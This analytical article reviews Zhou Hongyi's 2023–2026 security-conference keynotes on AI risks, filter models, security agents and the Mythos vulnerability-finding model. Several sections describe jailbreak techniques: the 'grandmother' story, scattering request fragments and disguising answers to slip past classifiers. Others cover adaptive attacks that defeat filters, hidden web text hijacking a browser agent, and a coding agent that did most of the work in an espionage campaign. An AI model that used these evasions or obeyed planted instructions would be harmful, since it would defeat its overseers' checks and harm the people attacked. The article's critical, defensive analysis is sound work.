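# Zhou Hongyi's keynotes on AI security at the Internet Security Conference, 2023 to 2026

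## The conference, the speaker and the 2023 keynote on the risks of chatbots

The Chinese company 360, also known as Qihoo 360, hosts the Internet Security Conference (ISC) in Beijing each year, and 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, gives the main speech. The eleventh conference opened on 9 August 2023 with speakers from outside the company, including members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, an official of China's internet regulator and a senior vice-president of the American security firm Palo Alto Networks, as Ma Jun (2023) reported in *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕* for the newspaper Global Times.

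360 makes antivirus software, a browser and a search engine, mainly for PCs, and earns about half its revenue from advertising. Its annual report (360, 2026) puts 2025 revenue at 8.69 billion yuan. Advertising brought in 4.39 billion, value-added services such as games and subscriptions 1.95 billion, and devices such as home cameras 0.80 billion. "Security and other" brought in 1.45 billion, about a sixth of the total. Zhou has joked that people who look at 360's advertisements are paying for its security work, according to TMTPost's *Founder of 360 Group Advocates for Open Access to AI Models* (2024). He is the company's chairman, general manager and controlling owner, according to 360's half-year report (2026), so when he talks about 360's products at the conference, he is also promoting a listed company he controls.

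According to a March 2024 notice on 360's website, Zhou was also a member of the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, China's top political advisory body. He planned to propose regulation of AI security at that year's session.

The United States treats 360 as a security risk. In June 2020 the Commerce Department put two Qihoo 360 companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms it names. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), cited a significant risk that the companies would help to procure goods and technology for military use in China. Suppliers need a licence for every item under the American export rules, and officials refuse applications by default. The Pentagon also lists 360 as a "Chinese military company". In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation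 of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), it cited 360's affiliation with China's industry ministry and its Ministry of State Security. Zhou, however, told the 2024 conference that the sanctions came because 360 had exposed 54 state-level hacking groups, TMTPost reported. Both accounts could be true, but neither department mentioned hacking groups in its reasons.

### Invented answers and safeguards that give way

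When Zhou warned the audience about chatbots in August 2023, ChatGPT was less than a year old and his company, 360, was already selling the same type of product. 360 had released a large model (the general-purpose kind of AI behind a chatbot) that March, and *360 upped ante in AI large language model* (Ma Si, 2023) reported a newer version in June.

Zhou's first complaint was that chatbots such as ChatGPT make up an answer when they don't have one and present it as fact. He didn't think this was always bad, and even called it the trait that brings the chatbot closest to human intelligence. It might give a novelist or scriptwriter a useful odd idea, but it would be disastrous if a doctor asked about an MRI scan and the chatbot reported a cancer that wasn't there.

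Researchers call these inventions hallucinations. A large model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one.

Zhou's other complaint was that users can talk a chatbot out of its safeguards. His example was the "grandmother" exploit, which was famous at the time. The user puts a request that the chatbot would refuse if asked directly into a sentimental story about a grandmother, and the chatbot continues the story and supplies the forbidden material. The developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, but also to be helpful and join in with stories, and a clever enough story brings the two kinds of training into conflict.

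Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who also spoke that day, argued that nobody can properly explain how a deep-learning system reaches its results or trace an output back to its cause, and that what the system learns depends too heavily on its training examples. If Wu is right, a developer can't simply find the part of the model that causes such faults and fix it. That makes Zhou's proposal attractive, since he wanted to leave the large model alone and put something else around it.

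### The small filter model

According to Ma, Zhou proposed using AI to deal with the weaknesses of AI. He described the idea with an old Chinese phrase about attacking someone's shield with their own spear.

1. A user's request goes first to a small, separate model, whose only job is to sort requests into acceptable and suspicious ones.
2. If the request passes, the large model answers it.
3. The small model then classifies the answer, and the system can withhold a bad one before the user sees it.

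The small model that acts as the filter doesn't need to be very capable, and Zhou stressed that it doesn't contain the criminal knowledge that the large model does. Someone who tricks it gets, at worst, a wrong "yes", not the bomb instructions that the large model might give. Checking the answer also matters because a disguise, such as the story about the grandmother, is usually in the question, while the forbidden material still has to appear in the reply.

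It also had an obvious market, because China's interim rules for generative AI services, published in July 2023, make providers responsible for the content their services produce.

Zhou claimed only that the filter would help "to a certain extent", and later research suggests that he was right. Anthropic, the American AI company, built a similar system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how one classifier checks the requests going into a model and another checks the answers coming out. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In its test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get round the safeguards, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The protected model refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic and needed about 24% more computing. Four participants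 still got past the safeguards at all eight levels of a public challenge in February 2025.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design. In one, the attacker breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through other text, such as computer code, and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the attacker persuades the model to disguise its answer, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that a classifier that sees only the answer doesn't detect the harm. To counter these attacks, their new system judges each answer together with the conversation that produced it. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

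Other filters have done much worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, several of them filters of this type, and adapted their method to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. A filter that stops known attacks may do very little against a person who has time to study it.

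This research also casts doubt on the most appealing part of Zhou's design, the filter's lack of knowledge. To recognise dangerous recipes in an answer, a classifier needs some information about what they look like, and Anthropic's researchers had to supply theirs with harmful examples. A small model may also fail to interpret a code or an obscure language that the large model handles easily, which makes it easier to hide harmful content from the filter.

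The filter does little about invented answers. A false report of a tumour contains no forbidden words or criminal instructions and reads like a true one, so somebody has to compare it with the scan to catch the error. Zhou treated both complaints as problems of content safety, but his remedy fits only the grandmother example. 360 did include "search knowledge enhancement" in the security package that Zhou presented that October. Looking up documents before answering is a common way to reduce hallucinations, but it can't establish what a particular patient's scan shows.

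### The trial of a model that judges alerts

After discussing the security of AI, Zhou spent the rest of the speech on using AI for security. He said that governments and companies had bought plenty of security equipment but were still disappointed, mainly because they couldn't see their opponents' attacks. He said 360 had the world's largest library of attack samples, as well as records of how attacks unfold from start to finish, and was now feeding that knowledge into a specialised model.

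In the trial, 360 had the model decide whether security alerts were real attacks or false alarms. Security software raises an alert whenever it notices something suspicious, and most alerts in a busy network are false alarms, so an analyst normally has to decide which ones deserve attention. Zhou said the model was 96 to 97% accurate and that 360 would start using it once it passed 99%. He added that a person does well to exceed 80%.

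These accuracy figures mean little without knowing how many of the alerts are real attacks, because accuracy is just the share of all verdicts that are correct. In an illustrative case, 100 of 10,000 alerts are real, and each judge is as good at recognising attacks as false alarms.

| Judge | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | False alarms flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
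| Person, 80% accurate | 80 | 20 | 1,980 | 4% |
| Model, 97% accurate | 97 | 3 | 297 | 25% |
| Model, 99% accurate | 99 | 1 | 99 | 50% |
| Rule that dismisses every alert | 0 | 100 | 0 | none flagged |

At 97%, three in four flags are false, and at 99%, half are. The rule in the last row ignores every alert and is right 9,900 times out of 10,000, so it scores 99% without catching any attacks.

In general, if *p* is the share of alerts that are real attacks, *s* the share of attacks that the model flags and *c* the share of false alarms that it correctly dismisses, then

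share of flags that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

If half of all alerts were real, the 97% model's flags would be right 97% of the time. When only one alert in a hundred is real, the figure falls to 25%, even though the model is just as accurate. For 90% of its flags to be real in that network while it still caught 99 of the 100 attacks, the model could wrongly flag at most 11 of the 9,900 false alarms. It would have to judge false alarms correctly about 99.9% of the time.

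A model that is 97% accurate would still be useful. It would cut the alerts an analyst has to read from 10,000 to 394, and the analyst could then discard the 297 false alarms. But it would also dismiss three real attacks, and a skilled, state-backed intruder may need only one missed alert. Zhou spoke of the model making the judgement instead of people, in which case nobody would look at those three again.

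In the remarks that Ma quotes, Zhou didn't separate the two kinds of error, describe the test alerts or say where the 80% for people came from. He also didn't say how 360 produced the answer key it needed to score a model at 97%. If its own analysts wrote the key by judging the alerts, and analysts are right about 80% of the time, then 97% would measure how well the model imitates analysts, mistakes included. A key built from attacks that investigators had later confirmed would be much better evidence.

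The trial also only partly fits his diagnosis that the worst attacks go unseen. A model that sorts alerts can help when the evidence is buried under false alarms, but not when an attack never set off an alert.

360 still moved quickly. It dates version 1.0 of its 360 Security Model to August 2023, the month of the speech. By March 2024 the model's functions included judging alerts, according to China Net's *报告:360安全大模型行业第一* (2024). That article is promotional and gives no accuracy figure, so it is unclear whether the model ever passed Zhou's 99%. The model later became the centre of 360's pitch. The company offered it free to buyers of its standard products in 2024, and 360's action plan for investors (2025) presented it under the slogan of governing models with models.

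### Short-, medium- and long-term risks

Zhou's August examples were all about chatbots as they then existed. On 13 October 2023, at a national academic conference on computer security, he put them into a larger scheme that divided the risks of large models into three stages, Sina reported. The short-term risks, which he called the most urgent, come from the model itself: network security, data security and the content it generates. The medium-term risk is that people use models maliciously, for example to fake a face or a voice in a fraud. The long-term risk is that a more powerful AI threatens human survival.

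In that talk, Zhou returned to the small model, which 360 would now also use to train the large model, not just to monitor it. He announced a framework for agents, meaning large models with tools that let them carry out tasks. He expected the framework to make the models more powerful while also constraining them, but in Sina's account he didn't explain how it would do both.

Zhou had changed his grouping of the risks by November, when Liu Yang and Li Xuanmin (2023) interviewed him for the Global Times at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, in *数据投喂泄露隐私,算法生成虚假信息*. He now limited the near-term problems to technical attacks, such as breaking into a system or poisoning a model's training data, and considered them relatively easy to solve. He had moved content safety to the medium term, along with the use of AI to help hackers with attack code and swindlers with fraudulent emails.

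The change in classification affects how much depends on the filter. In October Zhou presented harmful content as an urgent problem for which 360 had a product. In November he said that keeping models from doing harm was a question that went beyond technology, described the safeguards built into large models as easy to attack, and offered the small filter as one approach. He now described the filter as screening only questions. The August design had also checked answers, which was probably the more useful check for disguised requests.

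Zhou offered no mechanism for dealing with the long-term risk. He wondered whether models that surpass human abilities would still be content to serve as tools, but argued that technology must eventually solve the problems it creates and that it would be wrong to stop developing it over problems that haven't happened yet. This is reasonable for invented answers and grandmother stories, because developers can watch those failures and patch them. It is much less reassuring for the risk he had himself described in October as one to human survival, because waiting for that problem to happen could leave nobody able to fix it.

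## The 2024 and 2025 keynotes, from security models to security agents

At the twelfth conference, which opened on 31 July 2024, Zhou warned that large models have flaws of their own and that criminals can use them to write attack software and build phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models* (Ma Si, 2024) reports him saying that ordinary security methods wouldn't be enough against such attacks, so defenders had to use AI as well.

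Zhou expected attacks on computer networks to shift from people fighting people to people fighting machines soon, and eventually to machines fighting machines, according to Ma Jun. Defenders were already falling behind because China was short of more than a million security specialists. Zhou acknowledged that the visible problem with large models themselves was still mostly harmful content, as it had been in 2023. But he expected new problems that nobody could yet predict, and he thought conventional methods would fail because AI is cleverer than ordinary software.

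To show what was at stake, he pointed to the outage earlier that month, when a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and disrupted air travel. He then described worse scenarios, in which a hacker who controlled a carmaker's servers might order its driverless cars to lock their doors or speed off, or a robot washing an old person's hair might receive an instruction to press harder.

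These examples show why security matters more as machines do more, but they don't show that the defence has to be AI. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident caused by a security product, and the obvious remedy is to test updates on a few computers first. Ma Si's article includes a better example of AI-assisted crime, a fraud in Hong Kong. Criminals impersonated a company's finance chief on a video call and got an employee to transfer HK$200 million. The employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office, and the same check before the payment would have stopped it.

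The case for AI is stronger when the problem is volume, as with the thousands of alerts in 360's 2023 trial. But the war between machines was still a forecast in 2024. Early that year, Microsoft said it had not yet seen particularly novel attacks that used AI, according to Cisco's 2026 guide to defending against AI-driven attacks. State-backed hackers were using large models for research, translation and help with code.

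### Six models, free with 360's products

By the 2024 keynote, the 360 Security Model had become six smaller models. Ma Si lists one each for detecting attacks, running day-to-day security operations, tracing attacks to their source, managing knowledge, protecting data, and analysing code for vulnerabilities.

The evidence for the last of these is the easiest to check. 360's researchers credited the model's code analysis with helping them find nearly 40 vulnerabilities in software for large models, including llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, and Dify, a tool for building AI applications. Outsiders can confirm that a vulnerability exists, which they can't do with an accuracy figure from a private test. It's less clear how much of the work the model did. In 2026, 360 assigned the job of finding vulnerabilities to an agent system, Tulongfeng.

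Zhou announced that the Security Model would be free for 360's customers. According to TMTPost, anyone who bought the company's standard products would get the model's standard functions, and existing customers would get a free upgrade. 360 wouldn't sell the model separately, because it had to work with the company's software on each computer and with its central analysis system, the 360 Security Brain. Zhou compared the change to replacing a steam engine with an electric motor at no extra charge.

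More accurately, 360 included the model in the price of its other products. Zhou justified charging for general models by explaining that a large model uses computing power every time it answers, whereas an ordinary program costs almost nothing to supply to one more user, so advertising can pay for it. The Security Model has running costs too, and 360 has to recover them from the products that customers buy with it.

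He also said that 360 had spent nearly 30 billion yuan on cybersecurity research over a decade, more than the next nine security companies combined. That is about 3 billion yuan a year, roughly twice what 360 earned from "security and other" in 2025. Advertising may have paid for the difference, or the total may include research that had little to do with security.

For consumers, 360 launched an assistant that let people choose among models from 15 Chinese companies.

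### Specialised models or larger ones

Zhou had argued for specialised models since at least June 2023. In a speech reported by China Daily (2023), he said that public chatbots had too little knowledge of particular industries, put customers' data at risk, produced unreliable content and cost too much. In a speech a year later, covered by Sina Technology's *Governments and businesses embracing big data need to find the 'star scenes'* (2024), he recommended that a government or company use several specialised models. He expected this to reduce the need for computing power and skilled staff, and to make the models faster and easier to train.

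In November 2024, Zhou told Ren Mingjie and Yang Jie (2024), in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, that developers could keep building larger models or fit models to particular jobs. He also thought the second course suited China because the country faced limits on computing chips and data.

This is sensible advice for many customers. A model that sorts security alerts doesn't need broad general knowledge, and a ministry that runs a small model on its own machines can keep its data there. But finding an unknown vulnerability requires reading unfamiliar code and reasoning through many steps, and large general models have become very good at both. According to Cisco, leading companies began restricting access to their most advanced models in early 2026 because of the security risks. Cisco tested its defences with two of these models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos, which finds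 and exploits vulnerabilities. A developer can also combine Zhou's two approaches by training a large general model and then adapting it to security work.

Zhou also argued that a few companies shouldn't control AI for their own profit. He said that 360 "strongly supports open source" and that open models, which developers publish for others to use and modify, would make companies across China more productive. Open models help his case for specialisation, since a company can adapt one with its own documents without paying to train a model from scratch. But customers could get 360's Security Model only with the company's products.

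### Hands and feet

A year later the conference's slogan was "All In Agent". In his keynote on 6 August 2025, Zhou said that companies had found two weaknesses in large models: they reasoned poorly and couldn't do a job by themselves. He said reasoning had improved greatly over the previous year, but models still lacked the "hands and feet" to use tools and would remain toys without them (Gu Yu, 2025, *360周鸿祎使用自动驾驶分级解析AI Agent的五个级别*).

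His answer was the agent, which runs a large model in a loop. The model receives a goal, plans the steps and calls a tool, such as a browser or a database. It then reads the result, stores what it needs in memory and chooses the next step. Zhou had explained the difference between a large model and an agent that June, in a talk that the news site Huanqiu covered. He compared a large model to a quiz contestant who can answer any question, whereas frying eggs takes a series of steps in the right order, such as cracking the eggs, chopping the spring onions and heating the oil.

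"Toy" is too harsh, because people can make good use of a model's text or code without letting the model take actions itself. It's also an odd word from a company that had spent the previous year promoting a security model, unless 360's other products count as tools for carrying out that model's actions.

Zhou sorted agents into levels, borrowing the idea from self-driving cars:

- **L1** is a chat assistant that gives advice or company.
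- **L2** follows a workflow that a person has set up.
- **L3** plans and completes a task itself, like an employee with one speciality, but struggles with problems that cross several fields.
- **L4** is a group of L3 agents that divide up a task and work together.

Gu Yu's headline mentions five levels, but the article describes only these four. An iTiger report on a later company celebration describes L5 as an exploratory type of agent that evolves by itself. BestHub's *Why 2024 Is the Year of AI Agents* adds that such agents would need no human to define them. 360 put its own product, Nano AI, at L4.

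The levels for cars measure how much of the driving a person still has to do. Zhou's levels work similarly up to L3, as planning passes from a person to the machine, but L4 depends on the number of agents. One agent that finished a month's work alone would stay at L3, while a group that did simple chores together could reach L4. The scale therefore favours a company that sells groups of agents.

Deep News's *360 Group Appointed as Co-Leader of AIIA Intelligent Agent Technical Research Working Group* (2025) describes how leader agents in Nano AI's groups divide a task among worker agents. The agents also share a memory. According to Gu Yu, the platform had more than 50,000 L3 agents, and a group of them could turn a one-sentence request into a ten-minute film in 20 minutes, down from two hours.

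### A thousand steps with few mistakes

The 2025 keynote included a success rate of 95.4% for L4 groups, which 360 said could carry out tasks of 1,000 consecutive steps. Long tasks are difficult because every step adds a chance of failure. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, the whole task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ.

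| Success rate of each step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.995% | 95% |

To reach 95.4% under these conditions, Nano AI could fail only about once in 21,000 steps.

It may not need to be that reliable, because an agent can notice a mistake and try again. If 1% of steps went wrong, the system would reach 95.4% by catching and repairing 99.5% of the mistakes before they ruined the task. This is most plausible when the agent can test its work, for instance by running the code it has written. A film is harder to test, because it will play even if a scene makes no sense.

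Another possibility is that most of the tasks were much shorter than 1,000 steps. Gu Yu reported that they used 5 million to 30 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, so some tasks were probably several times longer than others. If the average task had 100 steps, one unrepaired failure in about 2,100 steps would be enough.

iTiger also reported figures for a single L3 agent: a 98.2% success rate over 100 consecutive tasks. iTiger wrote "tasks" where Gu Yu wrote "steps", but if the two words mean the same thing here, the figures can be compared. An L3 agent with that record would complete 1,000 steps about 83% of the time. To raise this to 95.4%, the group would have to prevent or repair about three quarters of the failures that a single agent leaves behind. Agents that check each other's work might manage it. They might also repeat each other's mistakes, particularly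 if they all use the same underlying model and read from the same memory.

The accounts leave out what counted as success, how many tasks 360 tried and who judged the results. A film may count as a success if it looks good to the person who asked for it, but an analyst who asks an agent to remove an intruder from a network needs to know that the intruder is gone. The 95.4% figure is therefore weak evidence about 360's security agents, even if it is accurate for Nano AI.

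### Agent hackers

Zhou warned that one hacker could direct a hundred or more "agent hackers" and launch automated attacks in bulk. The English version in Ma Si's *AI roadmap key to staving off challenges* (2025) uses "hundreds", which is slightly stronger than the Chinese.

Attackers don't have Nano AI's problem with unreliable agents. Suppose each agent has only a 1% chance of breaking into its target. If a hundred of them independently attack a hundred different targets, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets in. The attacker can ignore the failures, which waste little more than computing time.

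Evidence for the warning came three months later. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described attacks on about thirty organisations by hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The hackers succeeded against a few targets. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work, so people still had to check its results.

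This supports Zhou's main point that a few people can now run many attacks at once, although thirty targets is a modest number and the agents were less dependable than his warning suggested. Anthropic detected the campaign by monitoring use of its own service and closed the accounts, a defence that Zhou left out of his argument. This defence wouldn't work against hackers who run an open model on their own computers.

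360 responded by building agents for defenders. Ouyang Shijia's *360 Security enhances cybersecurity service with AI* (2025) reports that the company launched a set of them on the day of the speech, along with a new version of its security operations platform. Zhou said that each agent used the Security Model as its brain and added hands and feet, and that L4 groups could copy the abilities of senior human experts. By December, 360 had more than a hundred security agents, according to Duo Zhu's *ISC.AI 2025第六届创新百强* (2025).

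If the copies are good, they would help with the shortage of specialists that Zhou had described in 2024, since a company can run another agent much sooner than it can train another expert. But the reports of the keynote don't describe any test comparing a security agent with a human analyst. Mistakes also do more harm when software can act on them. An agent that wrongly marks an alert as an attack might disconnect a hospital's server, while a model that only flags alerts would waste an analyst's time.

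*智能体安全实践报告*, a study of agent security in practice by researchers at 360 and Tsinghua University, reported more than 20 vulnerabilities in open-source agent software. It also described how an agent reads web pages and other outside material to decide what to do next, although its model can't reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in that material. In one test, the researchers used hidden text on a web page to take over an agent that was controlling a browser. When several agents work together, a planted instruction can spread because one agent's output becomes another's input. The researchers concluded that most agents still need human judgement.

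This matters a great deal for security agents, because their job is to read material that attackers wrote, such as suspicious emails and the code of malicious programs. An attacker who knows that an agent will read an email can tailor it to the agent.

### Governing models with models

The idea behind Zhou's 2023 filter gradually became a slogan. At the 2024 conference he was already using the phrase *yi mo zhi mo* (以模制模), "restrain models with models", to mean that only large models could solve the security problems of large models.

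By the time Zhou explained the phrase at a forum in Tianjin on 29 May 2025, its meaning had widened to include using the Security Model to improve digital defences in general, according to Gu Yu's *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战* (2025). Zhou was also more worried about what AI might do than he had been in 2023. An agent that hallucinated or was taken over by an attacker might send an important email to the wrong person or stop a production line.

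In the same speech Zhou asked regulators to be lenient. He defended hallucination again, this time for helping models suggest new drug molecules, and argued that companies deserved some tolerance for ordinary errors inherent in the technology. His precedent was the "safe harbour" rule of the early internet, which protects a website from liability for what its users post, as long as it removes unlawful material after a complaint. The comparison isn't very close, because a website's users write the posts, whereas the developer's own model produces the false answer. It fits agents even less well, because somebody has to bear the owner's losses from the halted production line.

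That September, 360 turned the slogan into a product, the Large Model Security Guard. Huanqiu reported that Hu Zhenquan, president of 360's digital security business, presented it as a combination of four agents. One handles content safety, which was the 2023 filter's only function. The other three handle agent security, software security and risk assessment.

Fan Feifei (2025) reports in *Security of large models crucial to bolster AI application* that Hu, not Zhou, also presented 360's white paper on large-model security, on 8 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. By then the middle character of the slogan was 治 ("govern") instead of 制 ("restrain"). The two sound the same, and Duo Zhu's December report uses 制 again, so the change probably doesn't mean much.

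According to Huanqiu's report from Wuzhen, the white paper focuses on risks that arise while a model is running and recommends two kinds of protection. The first, "add-on" security, is the Security Guard, which Hu compared to a bodyguard. It works outside the model and responds to threats as they appear, much as the 2023 filter did. The second is "platform-native" security, which Hu compared to built-in armour. 360 builds it into the systems around the model: the store of company documents the model draws on, the platform where customers build and run agents, and the program through which people use them.

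The built-in protection is the more important addition, because a filter that reads only text can miss a harmful action. An agent might open a confidential file and then send an email, and each step could look normal. A document store that blocks the agent's access to the file prevents the leak even if an attacker has fully manipulated the model. The researchers from 360 and Tsinghua likewise recommended giving an agent only the tools and permissions its job requires. Such limits are mostly ordinary access control, which companies used long before large models, so the strongest part of 360's plan for governing models may not need another model.

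## The 2026 keynote's argument that China needs its own Mythos

At the fourteenth conference, on 24 June 2026, Zhou spoke mainly about Mythos, an American model that finds software vulnerabilities and writes code to exploit them. Anthropic had previewed it in April. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic held back a general release largely because Mythos could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix their own vulnerabilities. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop exporting a less powerful version to any country or foreign national, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Zhou called that version Fable 5. He said the order also covered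 Mythos 5, the preview's successor, and that Anthropic had switched both off for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were American.

Zhou's argument, in the transcript that Sina published as *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026) and in press reports of the speech, has five steps:

1. For thirty years, network security rested on vulnerabilities being hard to find. Software contained plenty of them, but finding a good one took rare skill and a lot of luck, so attackers had few to use and defenders could just about cope.
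2. AI makes finding them fast and cheap. Zhou said that Mythos may need less than $1,000 of computing, on average, for each valuable vulnerability.
3. American organisations can use Mythos to scan Chinese systems, while Chinese organisations can't use it at all.
4. China therefore faces a second "one-way transparency". In the first, foreign APT groups (skilled and often state-backed hacking teams) hid in Chinese networks for years without anyone seeing them.
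5. China needs an equal capability, which would deter attacks as nuclear weapons do.

360's own answer to Mythos, an agent system called Tulongfeng, came out the same day.

### The price of a vulnerability

Zhou's best example was a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, for 27 years. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived. OpenBSD didn't properly check a number in that report. An attacker could choose a value that overflowed the system's arithmetic and so met two conditions that should never both be true. OpenBSD would then try to write to an invalid memory address and crash. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* explains that an attacker could repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over the internet.

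The same article provides a check on Zhou's figure. Anthropic ran Mythos on OpenBSD a thousand times for just under $20,000 and got several dozen findings. If that means between 36 and 60, each cost roughly $330 to $560, which fits Zhou's claim. But he was talking about valuable vulnerabilities, and the findings probably varied a lot. If the 27-year-old flaw was the only serious one, finding it cost nearly $20,000, and it let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. The computing bill also excludes the cost of having people check findings and fix the code. Still, $20,000 is very little for finding a flaw that experts had missed since 1998.

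His claim that costs have fallen a thousandfold is weaker. Zhou said that a good zero-day, a vulnerability the software's maker doesn't know about, can sell for a million dollars or more on the black market. If he reached his figure by dividing that price by $1,000 of computing, he compared a sale price with the cost of finding a vulnerability. The sale price also includes the value of secrecy, the seller's profit, and often a working means of attack.

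Mythos also finds much less in some programs than in others. Lü Dong, in a November 2026 commentary for the news site Guancha that strongly favours 360, describes a test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos reported five problems, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was of low severity. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, said the fuss about Mythos was mainly marketing. Yet Lü also reports Anthropic's count of more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities after a month of Glasswing. Both results are believable, because curl is a mature program that people had already checked very carefully, and most software gets far less scrutiny.

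Zhou's point about patches is more worrying than his multiples. Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the new version of the program with the old one. Zhou described a software maker releasing a patch in the morning and an AI working out the flaw by midday, testing an attack in the afternoon and using it that evening. Organisations that take weeks to install a patch would be vulnerable even if no foreign government were targeting them.

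### What the other side can see

Zhou's phrase "one-way transparency" changed meaning between its first and second uses. It first described an APT group inside a network, which can read the files and watch the staff work. It then described someone who knows of a flaw in a program, but that person can't see any of this until they reach a computer running the program, break in and avoid detection. Zhou summed up the new danger as a fast and numerous enemy facing a slow and outnumbered China, which is a problem of speed and manpower more than of visibility.

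He also said that 360 had spent twenty years on the first problem and could now detect, capture and trace nearly every attack program that entered China's core networks. If so, an intruder who used a newly found flaw would still have to get past 360's detection. Zhou could fairly answer that a few human experts can't investigate thousands of intrusions at once, but that is an argument for automated defenders, not necessarily for a Chinese Mythos.

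Zhou is probably right that American organisations can search Chinese software for flaws. Open-source code is available to everyone, and Anthropic says Mythos Preview has found zero-days in closed-source software too, with very little human steering (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*).

But China also benefits from Glasswing. When Microsoft fixes Windows, or OpenBSD's maintainers fix the 27-year-old crash bug, users in China can install the same patch. China loses most where it relies on its own products, because Glasswing members have little reason to look for flaws in a Chinese database and report them to its maker.

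China was not the only country without access at the start. In April, Ma Jun reported that no South Korean company was on Anthropic's published list, and that the president of Germany's central bank wanted access for affected institutions. By June, Zhou counted more than 200 organisations in 15 countries, which he described as core American allies and operators of critical infrastructure.

Zhou thought the export order showed that Washington wanted a monopoly. He said the official reason was that someone had got round Fable 5's safeguards, which happens to large models all the time. But he also said that anyone who got round these safeguards might gain the abilities of Mythos. That is a good reason for a government to worry, whether or not it also wants a monopoly, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos for a similar reason two months before the order.

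### Can a vulnerability deter anyone?

Zhou said there had never been a real nuclear war because both sides had the weapons and deterred each other, and that cybersecurity was no different. He asked for an "equivalent strategic deterrent capability", according to the translation in The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) uses "reciprocal" instead of "equivalent".

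The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in *Thermonuclear cyberwar* (2017) that cyber weapons depend on secrecy, unlike a nuclear missile, which still works after the enemy has seen it. If China told the United States which flaw it would use against an American power grid, the grid's operator would fix the flaw, but without being told, the United States wouldn't know what to fear.

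Zhou also wants China to find and patch its own vulnerabilities before anyone else finds them, according to Sina's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全，中国拥有自己的Mythos应对新风险* (2026). Patching software that only China uses doesn't weaken its deterrence. But when China finds a flaw in Windows, it has to choose between telling Microsoft, whose patch will also protect American computers, and keeping the flaw as a weapon, which leaves its own computers open to anyone else who finds it.

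The United States has had a bad experience with the second choice. Its National Security Agency reportedly kept a Windows flaw secret for about five years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting it in April 2017. A month later, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which hit British hospitals and Chinese universities. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, but many victims hadn't installed it.

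Before AI, zero-day exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, according to *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's study of more than 200 of them for the research organisation RAND. The study estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. If AI multiplies that rate by *k*, the share still secret after *t* years is 0.943ᵏᵗ.

| Speed of discovery by others | Still secret after a year | Time until others have found half |
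|---|---|---|
| As in the RAND study | 94% | 12 years |
| 10 times as fast | 56% | 14 months |
| 100 times as fast | 0.3% | 6 weeks |

Zhou himself claims that Mythos brings a hundredfold increase in speed. The calculation is rough, because two AI systems may search in different places and find different flaws. But if he is even partly right about speed, a stockpile of vulnerabilities would lose its value quickly.

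The value of fixing flaws depends on how many there are. In his 2014 speech *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the American security specialist Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each fix makes software noticeably safer and takes a weapon away from the enemy. If they are dense, fixing them one at a time achieves little because the enemy will just find another. Zhou's case for patching depends on flaws being sparse, but his case for deterrence depends on their being dense. According to Sina's account, he believes nobody can ever find them all, which is why 360 also announced an automated defence system, Yitianzhen. The curl test suggests that flaws can become quite sparse in a well-maintained program.

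Zhou's best reply is that the deterrent is the ability to keep finding vulnerabilities, not a stockpile of them. He said in the keynote that this ability was now the greatest danger, rather than any particular vulnerability. If so, China could disclose one flaw after another, and each disclosure would show that it could find more. Patching is also slow. According to daily.dev's summary, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched when Anthropic first described them. A country that kept finding new ones could have a fresh supply for years.

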